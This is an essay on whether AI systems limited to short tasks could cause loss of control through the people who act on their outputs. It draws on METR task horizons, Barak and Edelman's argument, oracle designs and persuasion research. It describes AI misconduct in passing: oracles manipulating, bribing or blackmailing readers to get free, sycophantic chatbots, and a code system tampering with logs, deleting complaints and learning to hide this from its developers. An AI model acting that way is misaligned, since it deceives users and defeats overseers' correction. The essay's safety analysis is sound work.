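# Could AI systems limited to short tasks cause loss of control through the people who act on their outputs?

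## What task horizons measure and what losing control means

In the AI safety literature, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost, or not at all. It remains hypothetical, and most accounts of it involve a system that pursues its own plan for weeks or months and gets around the people who try to stop it. In the *International AI Safety Report*, on which nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advised, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge that loss of control would likely require AI systems to operate autonomously over extended periods. A system that fails at tasks longer than an afternoon's work does not meet that condition, but it may not follow that such a system could never take control from anyone.

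But a system limited to short tasks can have users who pursue long projects. A company director, for example, might consult a chatbot every morning even though it fails at most tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day. The director keeps notes, has a staff and a budget, and can stick with a project for ten years. The chatbot does a few minutes of work at a time, and the director carries the project forward between sessions. A human-mediated route to loss of control is one on which people take the decisive steps after reading or hearing an AI system's output. Whether such a route exists depends partly on how short the system's tasks have to be, and partly on what would count as having lost control.

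### How METR measures the length of a task

The usual measure of how long a task an AI system can complete comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the 50% task-completion time horizon, or task horizon for short, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

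To find it, METR first times people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the AI system and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For tasks without reliable human times METR falls back on experts' estimates or on times from its own quality checks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model then attempts each task six times, inside a program that gives it tools and lets it take many steps, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

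p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, p(t) the chance that the model succeeds, h the 50% horizon and β the steepness of the drop. At t = h the chance is one half. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the value of t at which p(t) is 0.8, and this is always shorter. With β equal to 1, a model that succeeds half the time at four-hour tasks succeeds four times in five only at one-hour tasks.

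Nearly all the tasks concern software, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result, which makes them cleaner than most real work. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, not someone who already knows the project. Success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster.

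METR counts solving a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task, because many people (or many copies of a model) could share the problems out. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. So a person who can break a project into independent pieces can get every piece from a system with a short horizon, however large the project. If the pieces depend on each other, somebody has to keep track of how they fit together. It is much less obvious that a person can do that for the system without also deciding the project's direction.

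### Where horizons stand in late 2026

Leading models are no longer short-horizon systems, at least on software, if the term means systems that are reliable only on tasks taking a skilled person minutes to a few hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of its successor Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR was running out of hard tasks. Its suite held about 230, none longer than 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

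Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced much longer tasks in an update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), relaying reporting by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

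The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Models also perform worse outside the test suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates with data on work inside two AI companies and found that, at 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Models are particularly weak at judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI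 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). A model with a horizon of a week on checkable software tasks may therefore have a far shorter one on the open-ended work that a bid for power would involve.

Even without that gap, the question about short-horizon systems would still matter after the new figures. Much everyday use of AI is still conversation, in which people ask for help with writing, studying or a decision and the model contributes one reply at a time, even if it could do a week's work alone. Cheaper and older models also stay in service after better ones appear. Finally, researchers have proposed limiting what a system can do by itself as a safeguard. Bengio and colleagues describe research on non-agentic AI, which predicts without pursuing goals. Such systems could be trustworthy by design and could help oversee less reliable agents. Non-agentic and short-horizon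 are different properties, but a safety case based on either assumes that a system that cannot carry out a plan cannot bring about the plan's results. That assumption needs defending if people can carry out the steps that the system cannot.

Much of the evidence on how people respond to chatbots concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Its 50% horizon in the first round of measurements was roughly nine minutes. The exact number matters little, because Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. GPT-4o was a short-horizon system on any reading, so skill at long-range planning cannot explain what its users went on to do.

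### What counts as losing control

Bengio and colleagues say loss of control would require three things: AI systems capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Despite the emphasis on autonomous operation, the capabilities they list include several that involve other people or systems: persuasion, deception, inferring what people believe and want, and delegating tasks. They define all of these by a system's outputs and the effects of those outputs, without assuming anything about inner experience.

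They also distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which broad adoption of AI erodes human control because people rely on it too heavily for decisions or other important functions of society. Their chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind, which they expect to require long autonomous operation. Over-reliance can develop without the system planning anything, so a short task horizon offers no obvious protection against it.

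Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature for *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a playbook on loss of control from the research organisation Apollo Research, and found no consensus on how to define the term. A bill before the US Senate would count a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which would include many ordinary malfunctions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is irreversible, while several expert statements require that there be no clear way to regain control.

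Stix and colleagues grade scenarios by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm), and distinguish three degrees. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. They leave human disempowerment out of scope because of its uncertain nature, so a society that slowly lost the ability to run itself without AI, with nobody killed, doesn't clearly fit their scheme. This omission matters here because such disempowerment is one of the outcomes people worry about most.

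These frameworks do include people as a means by which control could be lost. Stix and colleagues warn that future, highly advanced systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more resources and permissions. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) list recruiting human assistance as a warning sign in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. They also expect loss of control to emerge gradually, as models exert influence across social, economic and decision-making domains, all of which involve people.

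Loss of control is different from harm, even harm to many people. If a man follows a chatbot's advice and loses his savings, one person is harmed, and he can stop consulting it. If a hundred thousand people do the same, the harm is grave, but control was never lost if the company can withdraw or retrain the model the next week and does so. Control is lost when the people who want to change or switch off the system cannot, or can do so only by accepting extreme losses. When a system acts through people, this could happen because devoted users protect it, because those in authority no longer want to correct it, or because an institution can no longer function without it. A large number of victims doesn't establish any of these conditions. A system that had captured the judgment of a few people in the right positions might meet the definition with no visible victims, at least for a while.

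How an AI system influences people also matters for control, because people who act on reasons they understand can drop the plan when those reasons fail. Bengio and colleagues define persuasion broadly, as any ability to convince others to believe or do something, including by giving them good reasons. Manipulation is narrower and means moving someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding of how. For example, a doctor could persuade a patient to consent to an operation by showing them the evidence, or manipulate them into it by playing on their fear of abandonment. The difference is hard to measure, and what current tests of manipulation can detect is a separate problem.

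### What a chatbot keeps between conversations

Language models are stateless, meaning that they keep nothing from one conversation to the next unless a person or program puts it back in. Training sets the numbers inside a model, and conversation does not change them. When it replies, the model has only what it learned in training and the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The window holds the company's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has added, so a chatbot can refer back to a remark from ten minutes ago. When a conversation outgrows the window, the application drops the oldest part or replaces it with a summary.

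Memory features in chatbot products work around this. The application saves notes about the user, or searches old conversations, and inserts the relevant passages into the window along with the new message. The model itself does not change. Users can do the same thing by hand by pasting in a saved file each morning, and some have kept a particular character going across many conversations this way.

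Forgetting and a short horizon are separate limits. A model can have the full record of a job in its context window and still fail, because one early mistake can ruin all the later work that depends on it. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI agents lose track of their progress on longer tasks and often cannot adapt to unexpected obstacles. A notebook helps a system keep track of its progress, but getting past an obstacle takes judgment. If the person supplies that judgment as well, it is harder to argue that the plan is still the system's.

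### Three views, and the facts that divide them

One view is that short-horizon systems leave people in charge. People keep the records, control the budget and make the judgments, so they can stop, and a system that cannot follow a plan cannot carry one out through somebody else. A second view is that people can supply what the system lacks. They can remember for it, believe it, carry out its proposals and recruit others, and together they and the system can do what it could not do alone. A third view is that people can lose control through reliance alone, without any plan by the system, if enough decisions depend on AI advice that nobody checks and nobody could replace.

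Much of this disagreement is about facts. If users' notes and saved prompts cannot keep a system's aims steady from month to month, its followers have little to be faithful to. If conversation rarely changes what people do, even a steady aim would have little effect. The cases of delusion and harmful acts after long chatbot conversations are the most disturbing evidence on this point, and also the hardest to generalise from. It also matters whether millions of conversations with one model push users in the same direction or in different ones, and whether people finish plans that an AI system began and could not complete. The argument from reliance depends on whether courts, hospitals, companies and ministries check the advice they get. All sides need to know whether existing safety tests, most of which examine what a model does by itself, would detect a loss of control that happens through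 its users.

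## The view that short-horizon systems leave people in charge

People who hold this view can expect AI systems to write better software than any engineer and still expect people to run companies and countries, because running them means pursuing aims for years among other people who are pursuing theirs. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make this case at length in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over...* (2022). The takeover they doubt is one by "3-dimensional chess", their name for strategies too elaborate for any human to follow. Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, now also works at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

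### Short-term and long-term goals

Barak and Edelman grant that someone may build an AI far better than all of today's humans in many fields. They judge a system's goals only by its actions. It has goal X if, in hindsight, the simplest explanation of those actions is that it was trying to achieve X. They call a goal long-term if it takes planning on the scale of a world takeover, over long periods and among many other actors. Winning a chess game and designing a cheap bridge that can carry a given amount of traffic are short-term goals. People can judge the bridge design on its merits when they receive it, but they can't judge a ten-year strategy for raising a company's value until the company has tried it.

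In this sense, a program that would take a skilled person a month to write is still a short-term product if tests can show that it works. A system could therefore have a long task horizon, as METR measures it, and only short-term goals. The argument is stronger when the horizon is also short, because the system then can't carry out a long plan even if it somehow has a reason to.

They argue that AI systems could take control from people only if two hypotheses are true. The first is that powerful AI with long-term goals will exist, which they accept for the sake of argument. The second, which they doubt, is that in several key domains *only* AI with long-term goals will be powerful. They think the second is necessary because a hostile AI would face people assisted by AI systems working as engineers, security experts and advisers. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and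 the other with a human chief executive and AI staff. If most of the power of AI comes from short-term systems, the human-led firm has most of that power too.

### Why superhuman planning might not pay

The all-AI firm would still win if its chief executive could plan much better than a person. Barak and Edelman doubt it could, because the world is too chaotic. A sophisticated weather model is much better than a simple one at forecasting tomorrow's weather but only slightly better at forecasting next month's, and far enough ahead no model improves on the seasonal average. They expect the same of markets and politics, so extra intelligence would help most over medium time horizons and progressively less beyond them.

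Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish data on the cognitive scores of men in elite jobs, taken from army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. They infer that processing a lot of information quickly is not what makes a good leader. The data are poor evidence for this, because if boards also select for charm and experience, and some candidates are just lucky, the average executive will be only moderately clever even if every extra point of intelligence helps. Edelman agreed in the discussion below the essay that this might be its weakest point.

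The claim about chaos is harder to dismiss. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Barak and Edelman's essay that wealth and technology have grown over long periods, whereas the weather fluctuates around a fixed level, and that this growth leaves a better planner plenty of room to get ahead. Barak replied that a simple model can capture the predictable trend and that nobody can predict the rest. Another commenter pointed out that a small edge can decide a conflict, as when one army can forecast the weather a day further ahead than the other. Barak and Edelman can answer that the human side will have the same forecast, but this further assumes that people's own AI systems are about as good as the enemy's and do as they are asked.

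The last part of their case concerns training. Suppose a system learns by trial and error, gets its reward only after H steps, and has a chance q of hitting a dead end at each step. The chance that a trial avoids every dead end is

(1 − q)^H

which falls exponentially as H grows. With q at 1% and H at 1,000, about one trial in 23,000 gets through. So Barak and Edelman expected developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, and they argued that a long-term goal would reliably emerge from such training only if it helped with the short-term objective. A model that predicts the next word could, in principle, improve its total score by writing "blah" over and over, since after ten or so the next "blah" is almost certain. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, did not do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

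Developers have since got much further with long tasks than this might suggest, judging by the week-long horizons on software tasks in late 2026. But a program can check the results of most of these tasks, and Barak and Edelman would still call such tasks short-term.

### What the person contributes

People stay in charge only if they contribute something that the system doesn't. Barak and Edelman distinguish an AI adviser from an AI chief executive. The adviser recommends a decision, such as selling a product at a loss, and explains how it would improve a measure that people understand, such as market share. A person makes the decision and judges the result. The AI chief executive has a strategy that nobody can explain briefly and that pays off only if the company follows it to the end, so its users would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would do so.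 In the adviser model, the person sets the goal and can reject the advice. If the adviser is a short-horizon system, the person also has to remember what happened in earlier tasks.

Others had proposed similar arrangements earlier. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which is far better than he is at planning routes but has no "utility" to maximise. The driver picks the destination and can ignore the route. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, called such systems planning oracles in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*.

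The power to veto a system's proposals protects people only as far as they understand what they are approving. A driver can see when a route leads into a lake, but someone who asks for a plan for world peace and gets a thousand steps may not notice that step 640 would kill everyone. This is less of a problem with short-horizon systems, because their proposals are usually simple enough to follow, though a person can also approve a simple proposal without thinking about it.

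Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, extended the idea from one tool to a whole economy in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some of them would develop new services, so the collection could become as capable as any general AI without any single system having an overall aim. People would choose the aims, and the organisations that commissioned the services would keep track of how the work fitted together.

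*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a design for the non-agentic AI mentioned earlier. One part of this "Scientist AI" would form theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions, stating how uncertain each answer is. The system would have no lasting goals and no preference about what the questioner did next. People would ask the questions and decide what to do with the answers. If used as a guardrail on AI agents, however, the system would estimate how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and would itself block the action if the risk was too high, leaving people only to set the threshold.

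Bengio and colleagues proposed a system to build because they expected ordinary AI agents to be dangerous; they were not predicting that AI would turn out this way. A system with no stake in the user's reaction has no incentive to slant its answers, but developers train ordinary chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies. Such a chatbot may be unable to follow a plan and still have a strong tendency to tell users what they like to hear.

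### What institutions add

A user with poor judgment may not reject any of an AI system's suggestions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this matters less than it seems to, because one user's approval rarely has much effect. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to take decades to change the economy. New methods can be invented quickly, but organisations have to find uses for them and rearrange their work around them, and they do this most slowly where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are watching.

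They also distinguish capability from power. A system may be able to write an excellent plan for buying up a country's grain supply, but the plan has no effect until a bank lends the money and sellers agree to sell. They expect supervising AI to become a growing share of people's work. They predict AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

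The need for other people's agreement considerably strengthens the case that short-horizon systems leave people in charge, since someone under a chatbot's influence would also have to persuade colleagues, lenders and officials who are not under its influence. This safeguard helps less where one person can act without anyone's consent, or where the lender and the official consult the same chatbot.

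### The argument in steps

These authors differ about what AI will be like, but one can assemble a common argument about short-horizon systems from what they say:

1. A short-horizon system cannot, on its own, carry out a plan long enough to take control from people.
2. It has no lasting aim either, because it is stateless and its training rewarded short tasks. The evidence on saved prompts and on one model's influence across millions of users tests this.
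3. Talking to it does not greatly change what people are willing to do. Experiments on persuasion test this, as do the cases of delusion and harmful acts after long conversations.
4. Any long plan that people carry out with its help is therefore their own, since they choose the aim and fit the pieces together. The test is whether people complete plans that an AI system began and could not finish.
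5. Other people and institutions check what reaches them, and can refuse it or switch the system off. Evidence on how institutions handle AI advice tests the first half. The second half depends partly on whether safety tests would alert developers that something was wrong.
6. So people remain in control.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, but a commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay described a way around it. Suppose a system's only goals are the short-term ones of writing a plan for long-term profit and carrying out the first step. If it did this repeatedly, it would behave as if it had a long-term goal. In a chat window, the user has to keep this loop going and can read each plan and stop. If a program runs the loop and nobody reads the plans, that check is missing, although the system would also need to be reliable enough to get through many steps without help.

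Kosoy challenged the second premise by arguing that training for short-term success can accidentally produce a system with long-term aims. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans ended up wanting many other things. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that short-term training could have this result. Edelman thought it possible, but replied that it would have to happen "all the time" for the second hypothesis to be true, because otherwise people could use the systems in which it hadn't happened. This is a good answer about the balance of power between people and AI in general, but it is less reassuring about a single model with hundreds of millions of users, because one accident would be enough.

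Their own test for goals is also a problem for this view. The test is based only on behaviour, so if a model nudged every user to depend on it, the simplest explanation of its record might be that it was trying to make people dependent. It would then have a long-term goal by their definition, even if it had never made a plan.

Barak and Edelman defend the third premise only briefly. They are sceptical of superhuman social manipulation because, they argue, anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone, or a child out of a toy, knows that greater intelligence helps little. The commenters were unconvinced, and the example is a bad one. People do get bones from dogs, by distracting them or offering something better. An argument also can't mislead a dog, because the dog can't follow it, but adults can follow arguments and act on them for years. Narayanan and Kapoor's version is more careful,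 because it concerns acts against a person's own interests, which people have reason to resist. But much of what a user might do for an AI system would not feel like a sacrifice.

Kosoy disputed the fourth premise, arguing that even short-term goals can be hard to specify. For example, people defending a network against a long-term AI may not be able to tell their short-term AI what counts as an attack. Barak replied that hacking is well specified, since experts catalogue and score vulnerabilities and anyone can run the code that exploits one. Kosoy conceded that hacking was a poor example, but asked how anyone would verify that a country's defences against biological attack were foolproof. This matters for human control because a person who can't say exactly what they want leaves the system to fill in the rest, and if it fills in enough, it may partly determine the person's goal.

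Another commenter asked what the human chief executive would actually do. An executive at Amazon can read perhaps 1,000 pages of reports a day, and AI systems could process millions of times as much. If that information matters to strategy, an AI in the top job has a large advantage. If short-term systems can analyse it and settle the strategy among themselves, the human is unnecessary, and the company has built a long-term planner out of short-term systems. Barak and Edelman could reply that the executive still decides what the company is for, and that this decision takes little information. One person does seem able to set a direction for a great deal of work they don't understand, but it is less clear whether they can notice when the work has drifted from that direction.

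Kosoy also raised the possibility closest to a human-mediated route, that an AI could use a person as a front while "pulling the strings behind the scenes". She expected many people to volunteer if the role brought them money and status. Barak had argued that people choose leaders who they believe share their interests, so an AI would have to be far better than a human rival to win their trust. A human front would avoid this problem. But Kosoy had in mind an AI that could plan for years, which a short-horizon system can't do. The person fronting for such a system would have to remember the plan and repair it whenever it failed, which would make the plan largely their own. This is probably the best reply available to defenders of the view, and it depends on the system having no steady aim that the person could follow.

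### How its defenders have changed their minds

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak (2025) still expects people to be able to stay in control, but for different reasons. He writes that institutions adapt too slowly for anyone to rely on them alone, which casts doubt on the fifth premise. He still argues that the balance of power is what matters. North Korea's arsenal might have let it rule the world two hundred years ago, but today it is a pariah state. Similarly, he thinks humanity could survive a hostile superintelligence if friendly ones outweighed it. This version relies on superintelligent systems for defense instead of the short-term tools in the 2022 argument.

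By March 2026 Barak thought that AI had arguably passed the level at which human supervision could keep it safe. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he put his hopes in models that monitor other models, and wrote that society was not ready for AI and showed no sign of getting ready. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he wrote that a current model "can conceive and execute long-term plans". His example was an OpenAI model that had refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry; the summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages. He and Edelman had never ruled out such planning. They had claimed only that it would not be AI's main advantage, and they had counted a scientific paper as a short-term product, so the proof doesn't settle whether AI can outplan people in business or politics.

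Barak now relies on "bounded misalignment". He argues that when current models fail, the failure is related to the task, as when a model cheats on a test it should have passed honestly, and that they don't pretend to do the task while pursuing some unrelated aim. Developers let one copy of a model monitor another, and Barak thinks this works because each copy does the job in its own prompt. He has said that this would be undermined if models turned out to have goals that persist across roles, or if companies deployed a single AI that talks to everyone and knows the full context. Neither development has much to do with task length. On his current view, a long-horizon system can be safe, and a short-horizon one would be a worry if it pursued the same aim in all its conversations.

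The essay had suggested that people might extract useful short-term parts from a dangerous long-term system, but Edelman agreed almost immediately in the discussion that this was more likely than not to be "extremely hard". Karnofsky has changed his view the most. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* he described a "real and large risk" that AI systems will develop dangerous goals of their own and defeat humanity unless people make specific efforts to prevent it.

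## The view that people can supply what a short-horizon system lacks

Taking control of a company or a country usually takes years. It also takes money, physical presence, and the legal standing to sign contracts and hold office. On this second view, a chatbot that is reliable only on short tasks would need only influence over its users, who have what it lacks. People already run ten-year campaigns, so if the chatbot's replies change what its users set out to do, the users can supply the persistence and the resources.

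The argument is older than today's chatbots, and its early versions concerned systems far more intelligent than any of them.

### Systems that only answer questions

One early proposal for making a very powerful AI safe was to let it only answer questions. Researchers called such a system an oracle. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined how people might control one. Locking an oracle away is not enough, because its answers are useful only if somebody reads and acts on them, so it still affects the world through its readers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) cites the earlier paper for ways an oracle might use its readers to get free: social manipulation, feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery, and answers whose side effects eventually lead to its release.

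All of these require a system that is trying to escape. But an oracle could also change events just because its developers reward it for being right. Suppose the depositors of a shaky bank ask whether it will fail this month. If the oracle predicts failure, they withdraw their money and the bank has a 99% chance of failing. If it predicts survival, they leave their money in and the bank has a 90% chance of surviving. The forecast of failure is more likely to be right, so training for accuracy favours it. This can happen even if the oracle has no memory, makes no plans and doesn't care what happens to the bank, because the depositors cause the failure by acting on the forecast.

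*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) discusses a similar bankruptcy and offers a general way to find such incentives. In its diagrams, an arrow runs from each thing to whatever it affects. Roughly, if the arrows lead from something to a system's reward, the system has an incentive to influence that thing. In the bank example, they lead from the answer to the depositors, then to the bank's fate, and then to the reward.

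Armstrong and O'Rourke put numbers on a milder case. A company would make a profit of x if the oracle kept quiet, and a published forecast of o changes the profit to

0.7x + 0.6o

If x is 6 and the oracle forecasts 6, the company makes 7.8 and the forecast is wrong. A forecast comes true only if o = 0.7x + 0.6o, which gives o = 1.75x, or 10.5. An oracle that earned its reward after publication would therefore learn to forecast 10.5, and the company would make 75% more than it would have without a forecast.

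Their remedy is a counterfactual oracle. Now and then, at random, the developers hide the answer from everyone, and a program later compares it with what happened. Only hidden answers earn a reward:

R = I × S(F, o)

I is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 otherwise, and S scores the answer o against the true value F. The oracle then does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way on 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero on the hidden forecasts but not on the published ones, because publishing a forecast changed the company's profits. Readers get a somewhat inaccurate number, but the oracle had no incentive to distort it. This suits warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that prove false once somebody acts on them.

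Only part of this applies to chatbots. A language model that learns to predict existing text cannot change that text, so this stage of training gives it no incentive to give self-fulfilling answers. Training on users' ratings is different, because a reply can affect the user's mood and beliefs, which in turn affect the reward. The score can rise because the replies improve or because the user becomes easier to please. Hiding the replies would not help, since users have to read them to rate them.

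Armstrong and O'Rourke also assumed an arbitrarily intelligent oracle, reasoning that a design that is safe in the hardest case is safe in easier ones. Their paper shows how a system confined to answers could act through people, but it is not evidence that a weak system could do much this way. One of their conditions favours short-horizon systems. They want an oracle's reward to depend on one answer at a time, because otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each harmless alone but dangerous together.

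### Persuasion without a long plan

In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo considered software that persuades people without having goals of its own. He listed six kinds of tool. Some already existed in weak form, such as the analysis behind targeted advertising and the feeds that choose people's news. Others were chatbots retrained to promote a conclusion, and "coaches" that read a conversation and suggest what to say next. The last two were drugs that make people suggestible, and inputs that make another AI system change sides. He thought the tools wouldn't have to be perfect to matter, and that a coach that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would already be a big deal.

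In Kokotajlo's account, the long horizon comes from ideologies, which have lasted for centuries. He expected their followers to use the tools to convert outsiders and keep themselves faithful. But he also expected progress to be gradual and defences to improve, so that societies would reason only modestly worse overall. Even that could matter, because a society that reasons less well is slower to notice and fix problems with AI. He gave the issue a 5% chance of being more important than alignment, and labelled the whole essay speculation.

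The essay's subtitle was "AI takeover without AGI or agency?" AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as people across most fields. When a reader objected that the essay did not describe a takeover by AI, Kokotajlo agreed that this part of the title had been a mistake. He still thought an odd kind of AI takeover was conceivable. In his example, some people, as a joke, set a persuasion tool to make its audience devote their lives to producing paperclips, then try it on themselves. It works so well that they keep using and upgrading it to keep their faith strong. The people do all the planning and conquering, but their aim came from the tool. Kokotajlo called this story "super unrealistic" and thought people were much more likely to use such tools to strengthen beliefs they already held.

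Another reader replied that the problem wasn't really about AI. Some values spread more easily than others, and anyone recruiting for paperclips would lose to somebody recruiting for a more attractive cause. This seriously limits the second view. If a system can move people only towards things they already find attractive, it can't use them for just any purpose. It could still lead them somewhere they would regret, as attractive causes have often done without AI.

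Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, connected persuasion to task length in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). She thought persuasive AI might arrive years before AI that could make general plans over months, because persuasion needs only short-horizon planning. A conversation lasts minutes or hours. Even if developers measure the listener's opinions several days later, training an AI to persuade is much easier than training it to act in the world for months. The data are also cheap. A developer with $100 million could pay people $20 an hour for ten-minute chats and collect 30 million of them.

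Barnes described three systems and guessed how likely it was that each would be technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning:

- A highly competent persuader, at 15%. Half the people who talk to it, having heard that it may lie, come away trusting it above other sources for the next few days.
- A companion, at 30%. After some months, half its users have an emotional bond with it, and it affects their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would.
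- An assistant, at 30%. It is so reliable on matters people can check that half of them prefer its advice to their friends' on matters they can't.

She called the numbers "very made-up". The definitions are more useful, because each describes how short conversations could have a long effect. Barnes pointed out that temporary persuasion is sufficient if people trust the system enough to come back before the effect wears off. The user's habit of returning then replaces the memory or plan that a long-horizon system would use. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that this trust would mostly be sensible, because it will usually be in people's interest to believe the AI. The essay argues that this makes the AI unlike a salesman, and that the difficulty will be noticing the occasional thing that is off.

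Barnes also gave reasons for doubt. She argued that people evolved among others who were trying to manipulate them, so few easy tricks should be left. The CIA's MKUltra programme looked for such tricks with little success. Developers can easily ask people what they believe after a chat, but finding out what those people will do a month later is harder, and people may profess a belief only to signal loyalty to a group. She put the threat at perhaps a tenth the size of more standard alignment failures, though she thought a quarter of such failures might involve persuasion across a whole society. Experiments have since measured some of the effects she was guessing at.

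Most of Kokotajlo's tools have users who want to convince somebody, but *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) counts any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs as persuasion, whether or not anyone intends it. Its example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer assigned to check whether the chatbot LaMDA used discriminatory language. He became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, which Google had never intended, and went public after Google put him on leave. Companies can also train chatbots to encourage attachment on purpose. The designers of Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot, optimised it for the number of turns in each conversation, and an in-house study found an average of 23, compared with nine in text conversations between people.

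Burtell and Woodside were unsure whether AI would persuade better than people. It can draft many replies and pick the most effective, it never tires, and it can learn from millions of other conversations. However, it has no body and no first-hand experience of things like restaurants, and people may distrust it. They argued that if AI systems came to hold most of society's persuasive power, people's beliefs could depend on the few who run the systems, or on whatever the training happened to reward. People might, for example, adopt beliefs that make them more profitable customers.

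This could happen without any system planning it, so it matters for short-horizon AI. Burtell and Woodside say less about why people could not reverse it. People whose opinions resemble a chatbot's have not lost control if they can still decide to replace the chatbot, although they may be less inclined to.

### Training on results

Barak and Edelman argued that developers would have little reason to train for long-term goals. Christiano's main objection, in the discussion below their essay, was that a system limited to short tasks could develop such goals anyway, from the way developers correct mistakes.

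His example is a company that wants an AI to write code. The AI knows a lot about programming, servers and users, but is no better than a person at long-range planning, and perhaps worse. The company can train it by having people judge whether the code looks right, or by running the code and rewarding good results. Results are usually more informative than people's judgments, and code becomes harder to judge by reading as the programmer gets better. Competition therefore pushes companies towards rewarding results.

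This rewards good code, but also anything else that makes the results look good. A program might alter the logs, delete complaints or mislead users about what went wrong. None of this takes a long plan, only the same short-term skills that make the system useful.

Eventually the company finds out, perhaps by talking to users directly or noticing that they haven't come back. It labels the incidents as bad behaviour and trains on them. The system may then stop tampering, or it may tamper only in ways that the company won't discover even later. In the second case, the company has unintentionally trained a system that considers longer and longer periods of time. Christiano compared this to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training data instead of the general pattern. Here, the system learns to avoid only the bad behaviour that the company would notice.

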